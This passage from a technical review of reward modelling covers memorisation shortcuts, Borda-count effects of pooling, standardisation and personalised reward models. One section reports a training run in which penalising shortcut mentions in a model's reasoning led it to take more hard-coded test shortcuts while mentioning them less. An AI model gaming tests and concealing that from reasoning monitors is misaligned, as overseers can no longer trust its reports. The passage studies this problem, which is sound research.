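All responses in Community Alignment come from one model, so the reward models could not use authorship as a shortcut. Information about the user was the second most important group of features for memorisation. Most of its influence came from people with no education beyond secondary school, whose choices the reward models predicted much less well when they had not trained on them. These people did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the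 collectors organised to include more people with less education.

Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as memorisation of how the dataset was built. This is plausible, but the group may also have had different tastes that the rest of the data could not predict. In that case, education would be a legitimate context variable that the reward model lacked. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so this dataset cannot separate the two explanations. The distinction affects what a developer should do, because a difference in taste may belong in the reward, while the date someone joined a study does not.

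Another strong predictor was the margin, meaning how much better the user had rated the chosen response. The reward models became very confident on wide-margin pairs they had trained on, but a wide margin barely helped on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasted capacity, because memorising the close calls would be more useful. On unseen pairs, the reward models also relied too heavily on length and on whether a response complied with the request. In PRISM, the pairs that most needed memorising included some where people had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word. Responses on divisive political subjects were typical of pairs on which the reward models did only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on them, which is expected when the better answer depends on the reader's views.

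Memorisation was probably higher in this study than it would be in normal practice. The team trained for three passes over the data to observe memorisation, although accuracy on unseen data was best after one. The main reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs on PRISM with 3 billion parameters gave closely matching results. The feature analysis found associations, so it does not prove that an unfamiliar author's style caused any particular error.

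### Why accuracy does not catch the problem

Held-out pairs normally come from the same collection process as the training pairs. In both, thankful messages follow good answers and the same 21 models write the responses. A shortcut learned from the training data therefore also raises accuracy on the test data. But when the policy produces responses, there is no next message yet, and every response has the same author. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can inflate evaluation scores, and they suggest testing reward models on user groups or response models absent from training.

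Such a test would catch a reward model that relies on recognising familiar authors, but not one that relies on thankful messages, because new users also thank assistants for good answers. To catch the second kind, the developer has to evaluate the reward model on the inputs it will have during policy training, when the next message is blank. In the thumbs-up example, accuracy would then fall from 86.5% to no better than 65.5%, and the two answers would get identical scores.

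### Inputs that the policy can rewrite

When the policy writes part of the reward model's input, optimisation can also raise the policy's score by changing that text instead of improving the answer. For example, a reward model that favours one author's style rewards the policy for imitating that style.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may want the reward to depend on that reasoning. It can reveal, for instance, that a model plans to pass a programming test by hard-coding the expected outputs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

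Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcuts were disappearing.

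In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts during training even without a penalty. The reasoning became less informative because it affected the score. A developer can avoid this by keeping the reasoning out of the reward and using it only for monitoring.

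### Including a variable in training and removing it from the score

Some variables affect people's choices but should not affect the reward. The order in which an annotator sees two responses is one. Omitting it can bias the reward, yet a new response from the policy is neither first nor second. The developer can solve this by including the variable in training and then fixing it, or averaging over it, at scoring time. Averaging in this way is called standardisation:

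r_std(x, y) = Σ_c w(c) · r(x, y, c), where the weights w(c) add up to 1

Here r(x, y, c) is the reward fitted with context variable c as an input. Fixing c at one value means giving that value a weight of 1.

Suppose response A's true reward is 0.2 higher than response B's, and whichever response appears first gets a bonus of 0.5. The interface puts the current product's answer first, which is A in 80% of comparisons.

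| Position of A | Share of comparisons | Gap, A minus B | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 66.8% |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 42.6% |

Overall, annotators choose A 62.0% of the time. A reward model that doesn't see the order fits that rate with a reward gap of ln(0.620/0.380) = 0.49, more than twice the true gap. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would give response A 73% of the time instead of 60%. The error can also reverse the ranking. If annotators truly preferred B, with a gap of −0.2, the same interface would produce a fitted gap of +0.10 in favour of A.

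To include the order, the developer fits

gap = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + p · s

where s is +1 when A is first and −1 when it is second, and p is the size of the bonus. The two choice rates imply gaps of 0.7 and −0.3. Half their difference gives p = 0.5, and half their sum gives r(x, A) − r(x, B) = 0.2. Setting s to zero when scoring therefore recovers the true gap. Averaging over the two positions with equal weights gives the same result, but weights of 80% and 20%, copied from the data, would give 0.5 and bring the bias back. Randomising the order during collection would have left only slight attenuation, with a fitted gap of 0.19.

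The developer chooses the weights and cannot determine the right ones from the choice data. Equal weights are easy to defend for presentation order, since nobody wants position to matter, but harder to defend for occupation. With gaps of +2 for clinicians and −1 for patients, equal weights give a standardised gap of +0.5, which favours the detailed answer. If the developer expects 80% of users to be patients and weights the groups accordingly, the gap is −0.4, which favours the plain answer. The developer could instead let the hospital that deploys the assistant choose the weights. Pooled training also has weights, but they come from whatever mix of annotators did the rating.

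The weights must be the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise the amounts f(x, c), which comparisons leave undetermined, would not cancel in the reward gap.

Standardisation also cannot fix a bad control. In the thumbs-up example, the gap between the two answers is zero both among users who wrote thanks and among those who did not, so every weighted average of the two gaps is zero. Standardisation cannot supply comparisons that nobody made, either. If the interface had always put A first, the data would contain only the gap of 0.7, and the developer could not tell how much of it came from the response and how much from its position.

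## Hiding who the annotator was

Most preference data don't include annotators' occupations, so developers usually can't standardise over occupation. They pool everyone's choices instead, and the training procedure determines how much each group counts.

Suppose 70% of the medical assistant's annotators are patients, whose reward gap (detailed minus plain) is −1. The other 30% are clinicians, whose gap is now +4, stronger than before. The mean gap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5, which favours the detailed answer. Patients choose that answer 26.9% of the time and clinicians 98.2%, so the pooled rate is 48.3%. A reward model that doesn't see occupation fits a gap of ln(0.483/0.517) = −0.07, which favours the plain answer. When the two groups were evenly split and the clinicians' preferences were milder, pooling only shrank the mean gap (attenuation). Here it reverses the sign because the minority's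 preference is much stronger than the majority's.

### Pooled training ranks responses by how often they win

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooled scores mean in general. In their model, the utility u(a, z) of a response a depends on a hidden context z that varies between comparisons, such as the annotator's identity, the month, the rating instructions or a random lapse of judgement. Given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or either one with equal probability if they tie. The reward model never receives z, so it can learn only p(a, b), the overall probability that response a beats response b.

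Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company trains it on customers' choices between responses, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of customers with low incomes and −1 to the others, its average value is +1.2, but 80% of the choices go against it.

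The central theorem concerns the Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to the alternatives:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all responses b

If there is unlimited data, every pair of responses is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any response any score, then response a gets a higher fitted score than response b exactly when its Borda count is higher, BC(a) > BC(b). The name comes from a voting rule in which voters give each candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

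The proof starts from the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, where no small change to any single score can reduce the loss. At that point, each response's predicted total wins must equal its total wins in the data. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

With two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, and the plain answer wins with 51.7%. With three, the Borda count can go against the majority. In Xing's example about attention, the best response won every majority vote but had a lower average win rate than the second best. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which differing tastes have the same effect.

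A developer could apply a different voting rule to the same pooled choice rates. Copeland's rule, for instance, scores each response by the number of alternatives it beats by a majority, minus the number it loses to. This would rank the best response in Xing's example first, but it would still rank the detailed medical answer and the Pell Grant below their alternatives, because each faces only one majority vote and loses it.

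### When pooling recovers average utility, and when nothing can

Pooled training does rank responses by their average utility under certain conditions. Let ε(a) be the amount by which the hidden context moves the utility of response a from its average. The Borda ranking and the average-utility ranking agree if ε has the same distribution for every response, is independent between responses, and makes small differences possible.

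Random misjudgements can satisfy this condition because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric around zero. Differences between groups of people often don't satisfy it. In the medical example, the gap is 3.5 above its mean for 30% of annotators and 1.5 below it for the other 70%, so it isn't symmetric.

When the condition fails, a better training method cannot solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, response a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half the people choose b in each population, so the two produce identical data. Any method must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of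 them.

This proof assumes that people never choose against their own preferences. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices, including Bradley–Terry choices. In one of their proofs, they take any group of people, multiply all their rewards by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each of them. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of the choices are now coin tosses. Increasing the multiplier and the number of indifferent people together can bring the data arbitrarily close to pure noise without changing the correct ranking.

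The pooled rate of 48.3% in the medical example is ambiguous in the same way. It fits a population in which the detailed answer is better by 0.5 on average and, equally well, one in which every annotator thinks the plain answer is better by 0.07.

### An incentive to misreport

Social choice theorists have long known that voters can gain from lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore can too. Suppose the medical assistant has a third option, refusing to answer, which everyone ranks last. Patients, now 60% of annotators, prefer the plain answer to the detailed one, and clinicians prefer the detailed one. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the plain answer wins 80% of its comparisons (60% against the detailed answer and 100% against the refusal), and the detailed answer wins 70%.

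Suppose the clinicians pretend to prefer the refusal to the plain answer. The plain answer's average falls to 60% while the detailed answer stays at 70%, so the clinicians make their favourite, the detailed answer, win by lying about a pair that does not include it. If the patients retaliate by ranking the refusal above the detailed answer, the plain answer wins again with 60%, but the refusal comes second with 50%, ahead of the detailed answer with 40%.

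A single paid rater has little to gain from this because one person's choices barely change the totals. An organised group of users voting on a product's answers could have more influence.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. In the mean-and-variance version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a, and the probability that it beats b is

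Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √( s_a² + s_b² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement due to hidden context, so it does not vanish as the data grow.

The method can detect spread because a divisive response sometimes beats much better responses and sometimes loses to much worse ones, which pulls all its win rates towards 50%. Detecting this pattern requires comparisons with many other responses. The formula also treats the scores of the two responses as varying independently, but in the medical example they move in opposite directions, because an annotator who likes detail more tends to like plainness less.

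In a simulation, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. For options of 0.8 and above, half the choices were made as if the option were worth twice its number, and half as if it were worth nothing. Average utility is therefore highest at 1, while the Borda count peaks just below 0.8. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional version correctly predicted a wide spread of values above 0.8.

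The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The hidden variable is which instruction the rater received. GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, so that the prompt would not reveal which instruction applied. The team then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both.

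Each reward model scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other gave the harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model agreed with the human choice.

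| Training data | Type of reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined | Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined | Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined | Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

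The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels rejected almost all the harmful responses but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness labels was a compromise, and it still preferred the harmful response in a quarter of cases.

The risk-averse versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. A harmful response that follows the user's request is very good under one instruction and very bad under the other, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. When they scored responses by the mean, both distributional versions had higher jailbreak rates than standard training.

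The categorical version's improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% corresponds to 22 fewer pairs out of 187. The mean-and-variance version improved on only nine pairs, which could easily be chance. The team measured only the reward models' scores and did not train a policy with those models.

Distributional models can also estimate how much of the variation in utility the text explains. This explained variance is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the total variance, which includes the spread within each response. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single value means little, since the two versions give very different values for the same labels, but the drop for the combined labels is informative and occurred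 in both versions.

Risk aversion is a sensible response to this disagreement, but it would be harmful in the Pell Grant example. Grant information worth 10 to a fifth of students and −1 to the rest has a 1st percentile of −1, while a bland response worth 0 to everyone has a 1st percentile of 0. A risk-averse reward model would therefore drop the grant information, as the Borda count does. The method detects disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose objection should count.

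These reward models were fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, so the percentages may not carry over to current models, but the Borda theorem does not depend on the language model. Shirali and colleagues later proved that DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, also ranks responses by Borda count.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven open reward models, also from 2023, favour. The study gave the models questions from US opinion surveys and converted their scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions. How closely this distribution matched people's answers depended mostly on the reward model, but the models were fairly consistent in which groups they matched best (their rankings of groups had an average correlation of 0.67). They matched people from the American South and people with less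 formal education best. Prompts that asked for a particular group's views did not remove the bias. The study did not test whether pooling caused the bias, which could also come from who did the rating or from the underlying language models' training text.

### Compromises that few people want

Pooling can also favour a response that is nobody's first choice. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, comparing coffees at random temperatures. A model trained on their pooled choices learns to serve a lot of lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. Between the two favourite temperatures, a warmer cup wins more of one annotator's comparisons and fewer of the other's, so the pooled scores change little across that range.

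Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text when they trained a language model on the pooled choices of two simulated annotators, one who favoured short sentences and one who favoured long ones. The model produced medium-length sentences much more often than models of either annotator's taste did. When the choices came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to produce both.

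In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, a second group at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. The groups are equally large, so short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative and rank first. The margin is tiny, so the trained policy would produce the three lengths about equally often. The main harm is that the policy no longer favours short and long summaries, the two lengths some people care about.

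The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of their examples, two equally large groups value three responses as follows:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit also ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. The order changes although nobody's preferences have, because the first and second responses split their direct comparisons almost evenly, so a few comparisons with the third can decide which ranks higher.

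Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using Pew Research Center surveys. For one question, 5,101 Americans rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options between "very likely" and "not at all likely". The researchers estimated each option's reward for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The third option had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. The fourth had the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change which one had the highest Borda count.

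The Borda ranking depended on how often the alternatives appeared in 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions, and in 136 the top option could change. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The respondents answered survey questions and never compared pairs of options, so these percentages also depend on the model used to estimate rewards.

### Repeated labels from the same person

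The simplest remedy is to link choices by the same person, since asking people the same question twice can distinguish firm disagreement from shared indecision. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a third explanation for an even split, which is that nobody wants to choose either response but the interface forces them to. Letting people abstain reveals this. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

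Knowing how much people disagree is not the same as knowing the average reward. Shirali and colleagues take the variance V of the reward gaps, estimated from such repeated labels, and fit a mean gap m through the approximation

pooled choice rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary training leaves out the second term. In their simulation, three user types had different favourites among 40 possible responses. Standard DPO preferred responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards those with the highest average reward.

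How well the correction works depends on the shape of the disagreement. With equal numbers of clinicians (gap +2) and patients (gap −1), ordinary training estimates the mean gap as 0.30 and the correction estimates it as 0.51, while the true mean is 0.5. With 30% clinicians at +4 and 70% patients at −1, the correction moves the estimate from −0.07 to −0.12, further from the true mean of +0.5. The variance shows how far apart people are but not whether the strong preferences belong to the minority. A third label from each person would resolve this case if the developer knew there were exactly two groups, because three measurable choice rates would then determine the three unknowns (the share of clinicians and the two gaps).

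If the developer knows each annotator's group and every group labels every pair, the method of Shirali and colleagues recovers the groups' mean reward gap exactly. They train only on pairs where all groups agree. Suppose the reward gap between the detailed and plain answers is +2 for a clinician and −1 for a patient. Both choose the detailed answer 23.7% of the time, and both choose the plain one 8.7% of the time. When they agree, they therefore choose the detailed answer 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Dividing by the number of groups, two, gives the true mean of 0.5.

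This method discards two thirds of the pairs in the example, and a larger share when there are more groups. The paper proves that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one must ignore every pair whose labels disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding these pairs, but requires training more models.

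### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so their response time contains information that their choice doesn't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model of decisions, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations at an average speed v, which is the difference in utility between the two options for that person. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches +b and the other when it reaches −b. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a reward gap of 2bv.

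In the medical example with b = 1, clinicians have v = 2 and take 0.48 time units to decide on average, while patients have v = −0.5 and take 0.92. Most people who choose the detailed answer are clinicians, so choosing it takes 0.65 units on average, compared with 0.92 for the plain answer. An analyst who knows nothing about the annotators can see that people who choose the detailed answer decide faster, and infer that many of them strongly prefer it.

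Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time such that the weighted choices average to the mean of v. They estimate b from the distribution of response times, and the fastest ones provide most of the information. Given enough data, this method recovers the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. It avoids the impossibility result because the data include response times as well as choices, and because they assume everyone shares the same b.

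They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' separately estimated preferences, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. With 5,000 choices, their method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry fit without response times levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the simpler method's estimate was already very close to the average.

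Comparisons of chatbot answers are a harder case because annotators spend much of the time reading, so a long answer slows everyone down whatever they think of it. A cautious annotator may also have a higher b than a hasty one. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems but includes no test on ratings of language-model responses.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for a related purpose. Their reward model receives a few of a new person's choices and tries to infer that person's preferences without further training. They prove that with choices alone, the model's predictions can remain wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times fixes this. The proof covers a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, so it does not show that choices alone are insufficient for every model. If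 one identified person follows the Bradley–Terry model, many choices by that person determine their reward gaps.

### Recovering groups by assumption

Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without any record of who made which choice. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which rules out only a method that works for every possible population. They assumed that there were exactly two annotators, each following a Bradley–Terry rule, and they had comparisons across the whole range of temperatures.

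Under a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between iced and hot coffee must equal the gap between iced and lukewarm plus the gap between lukewarm and hot. Pooled choices from two people with opposite tastes break this rule. If two tastes are the only possible explanation, we can infer the tastes from how the choices break it. But in Xing's example, annotators with identical tastes broke the same rule because some differences were harder to notice. Fitting a two-group model to those choices could produce two groups that did not exist.

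The assumption therefore adds information that the data lack, and it can be wrong. The method also requires knowing the number of groups in advance, and it failed in the researchers' larger experiment with sentences.

### Whether average reward is the right target

So far, a pooled ranking has counted as wrong whenever it differed from the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues defend that standard with a proof. Choices cannot reveal the absolute level of a person's rewards, so a rule for combining people's rewards should give the same ranking whatever those levels are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Judging each response by the reward of the person who likes it least, for example, does not, because adding 10 to one person's rewards could change who that person is and therefore the ranking. Equal weights then seem the natural choice.

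This argument deals with the level of each person's rewards but not with their units. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently someone chooses, relative to the noise in their choices. The clinicians' gap of +4 means they choose the detailed answer 98% of the time. They may be this consistent because they have a lot at stake, or just because they find it easy to see which answer is more complete. If their judgements are twice as precise as the patients', we need to halve their gap to +2 before comparing the two groups. The mean gap is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the plain answer is better on average after all.

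Weighting people by the intensity of their preferences thus requires comparing those intensities across people, which can't be done from their choices alone. Response times make the comparison possible only if everyone has the same b. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat a measure of intensity as the way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

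The Borda count avoids comparing how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings of the alternatives. An annotator's favourite is at the top of their ranking whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest, which limits the influence of extreme preferences. But a percentile depends on which alternatives are available, so changing the sample of alternatives can change the overall ranking.

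Limiting the influence of extreme preferences can be good or bad. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The average gap is −0.6, so choosing by average reward protects the minority, while pooled training favors the majority's choice. But averaging would also let a small group with intense prejudices block a response that everyone else mildly prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

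Average reward is easier to defend when the strength of a preference reflects a stake others can recognise, such as whether a student can afford college, than when it reflects confidence or indignation. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In the medical example, either rule gives one group the answer it likes less, unless the reward model can take into account who is asking.

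## Showing the reward model who the user is

A personalised reward model's scores depend on who the response is for. If the medical assistant's reward model receives the user's occupation, it can fit a gap of +2 for clinicians and −1 for patients instead of a single pooled gap. The policy can then give each group the answer it tends to prefer.

For this to work, the policy must also receive the user's occupation. If only the reward model receives it, the policy can't vary its responses by occupation, so it learns to maximise the average score over the users in its training. This averaging is standardisation, weighted by the mix of users. It reduces the attenuation that pooled training causes, so a developer who wants one policy for everyone can still benefit from a personalised reward model.

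### When an annotator can stand in for a user

The reward model receives the annotator's identity during training and the user's identity during scoring. These are the same person if people rate answers to their own questions and the product stores their votes. With paid raters, the model has to predict what the user would want from a stranger's choices.

Clinicians who rate answers for pay can stand in for clinicians who use the assistant if the two groups would make the same choices on average. They may not, because people who take on rating work may be younger, or more patient with long texts, than people who consult an assistant between appointments. The developer can check by collecting some votes from real users. If clinician annotators choose the detailed answer 88% of the time and clinician users choose it 65%, occupation alone is not enough to predict users' preferences from annotators'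 votes.

The annotator must also be choosing on their own behalf. If the instructions told clinicians to pick the answer that a patient would understand better, their choices reflect what clinicians believe patients want. Labelling those choices "clinician" would teach the reward model that clinicians want such answers for themselves. A dataset should therefore record both who each annotator was and whom they were choosing for.

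Finally, clinicians must have rated the kinds of prompts and responses that the reward model will score for them, a condition called overlap. Otherwise the reward model can only extrapolate how occupation affects preferences in those cases.

### Ways of describing a person

The simplest description of a user is a demographic label, such as an age band or an occupation. A developer can add the label to the prompt as text or train a separate reward model for each group. Either method works for new users with no rating history, but everyone in a group gets the same reward for the same response. If patients disagree with each other, pooling their preferences still shrinks the fitted reward gap between two responses.

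Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer the description from choices instead. In their method, VPL, an encoder network takes a few comparisons by one person and produces a normal distribution over a vector z. The reward model receives a random draw from that distribution and computes r(x, y, z). Training maximises

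log-likelihood of the person's choices given z − KL( distribution of z ‖ fixed prior )

The first term makes z useful for predicting choices. The second keeps z close to a standard distribution, so the encoder cannot assign each annotator an arbitrary code. The only extra information required is which comparisons came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the fitted rewards varied widely with z, which makes it harder to train one policy for everybody. They replaced each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that response to others in the data. This is the Borda count for a single person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

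PAL, a method from 2024, describes people as mixtures of prototypes. As *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, PAL learns a small number of ideal points that everyone shares and places each person's own ideal point at a weighted average of them. One version then scores a response by how close it is to that person's point in a learned space.

LoRe itself applies the weights to scores instead of ideal points. It learns B shared reward functions, R₁ to R_B, and gives person u the reward

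r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · R₁(x, y) + … + w_uB · R_B(x, y)

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Once B − 1 of the weights are known, the last one follows, so each person has B − 1 free parameters. With eight shared functions, that is seven numbers per person. In the LoRe experiments, the shared functions were linear in a frozen reward model's internal state, which has 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward for each person would have needed 4,096 parameters. For a new user, the developer freezes the shared functions and fits only the weights.

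Suppose R₁ gives the detailed answer a gap of +2 and R₂ gives it a gap of −1. A person with weight w on R₁ has a gap of 3w − 1. A typical clinician has w = 1, a typical patient has w = 0, and a patient who used to work as a nurse might have w = 0.6 and a gap of +0.8. Nobody's gap can be below −1 or above +2.

Profiles can also be written in ordinary language. SynthesizeMe (2025) infers a persona from someone's past choices and adds it to the reward model's prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that a fixed persona is too rigid, because the same person may want brevity while driving and more expressive answers in casual conversation. Their reward model is a language model that writes a new persona for each question, derives weighted criteria from it, and scores each response against them. It can repeat this several times and average the scores, and can also add scores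 based on the histories of similar people.

| Method | Description of the person | Parameters fitted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | Group membership | None |
| VPL | Vector computed from a few comparisons | None |
| PAL | Weights on B prototypes | B − 1 |
| LoRe | Weights on B shared reward functions | B − 1 |
| SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM | Written persona, with criteria in P-GenRM | None |

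A user can read a written profile and correct it, which is hardly possible with a vector.

### Demographic labels against individual histories

In their P-GenRM experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared how well language models predicted people's choices with no information about the person, with the person's demographics, and with some of the person's past choices. They used a subset of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for questions where personal taste should matter.

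| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so demographics made no clear difference, but past choices added three to four points. In a smaller test with OpenAI's o3, accuracy was 62.4% without user information, 63.3% with demographics and 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices. People's own written instructions on how an AI should behave worked about as well as the inferred persona, at 64.2%.

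These figures may overstate how much histories reveal about individuals. A history reflects both one person's tastes and what PRISM participants generally like, and the prompted models had not trained on PRISM. An ordinary 8B Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the population's choices reached 63.3% with no information about the person, seven points better than the prompted model with a history.

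The ordinary reward model also beat several personalised ones: VPL (58.3%), PAL (56.7%), and a trained reward model with SynthesizeMe personas (62.8%). P-GenRM did better, at 65.3%, and averaging many scores raised this to 68.1%. Part of its advantage could come from writing out criteria before scoring, which might help even without a user's history.

The early results for VPL look much stronger because the users were simulated. Poddar and colleagues created two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. With a reward model based on GPT-2, VPL reached 74.75% accuracy, while the pooled model reached 49.84%, no better than chance. With four types, who sometimes agreed, VPL reached 61.49% and the pooled model 53.48%. VPL can clearly identify a few sharply different types from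 a few choices, but real people may not fall into such types.

### Benchmarks with personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the right answer depends on the person. It has 2,830 items on art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture, each from a different user. Every item includes a question, some of the user's past posts, and a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each item, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them.

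Without the user's posts, the highest accuracy in any of the three domains was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash. When the same model received the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%, so the task is easy for a judge that is told what the user wants.

A reward model given no information about the user should score 50% on a purely personal choice. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to an overlap between personal wishes and generally good advice. Differences in response quality probably contributed too, since a reward model can use them without this information. Human raters scored the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55.

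Trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, including VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, scored between 48.76% and 67.60%. This is a weak test of the original methods. The benchmark has only one question per user, so VPL and PAL had no past comparisons to learn from, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to use text profiles. The models were also trained on a different dataset.

Adding the user's raw posts to the prompt of a general reward model made it less accurate. Such models learn from prompts and responses, so old posts on other subjects are unfamiliar input. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a profile, a list of points the user would probably want covered. Giving the reward model this profile instead of the posts recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the result without a profile. For the trained 8B models, profiles raised accuracy in 12 of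 15 combinations of method and subject, by up to 7.4 points. Results for the 3B models were mixed. For example, the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on lifestyle questions.

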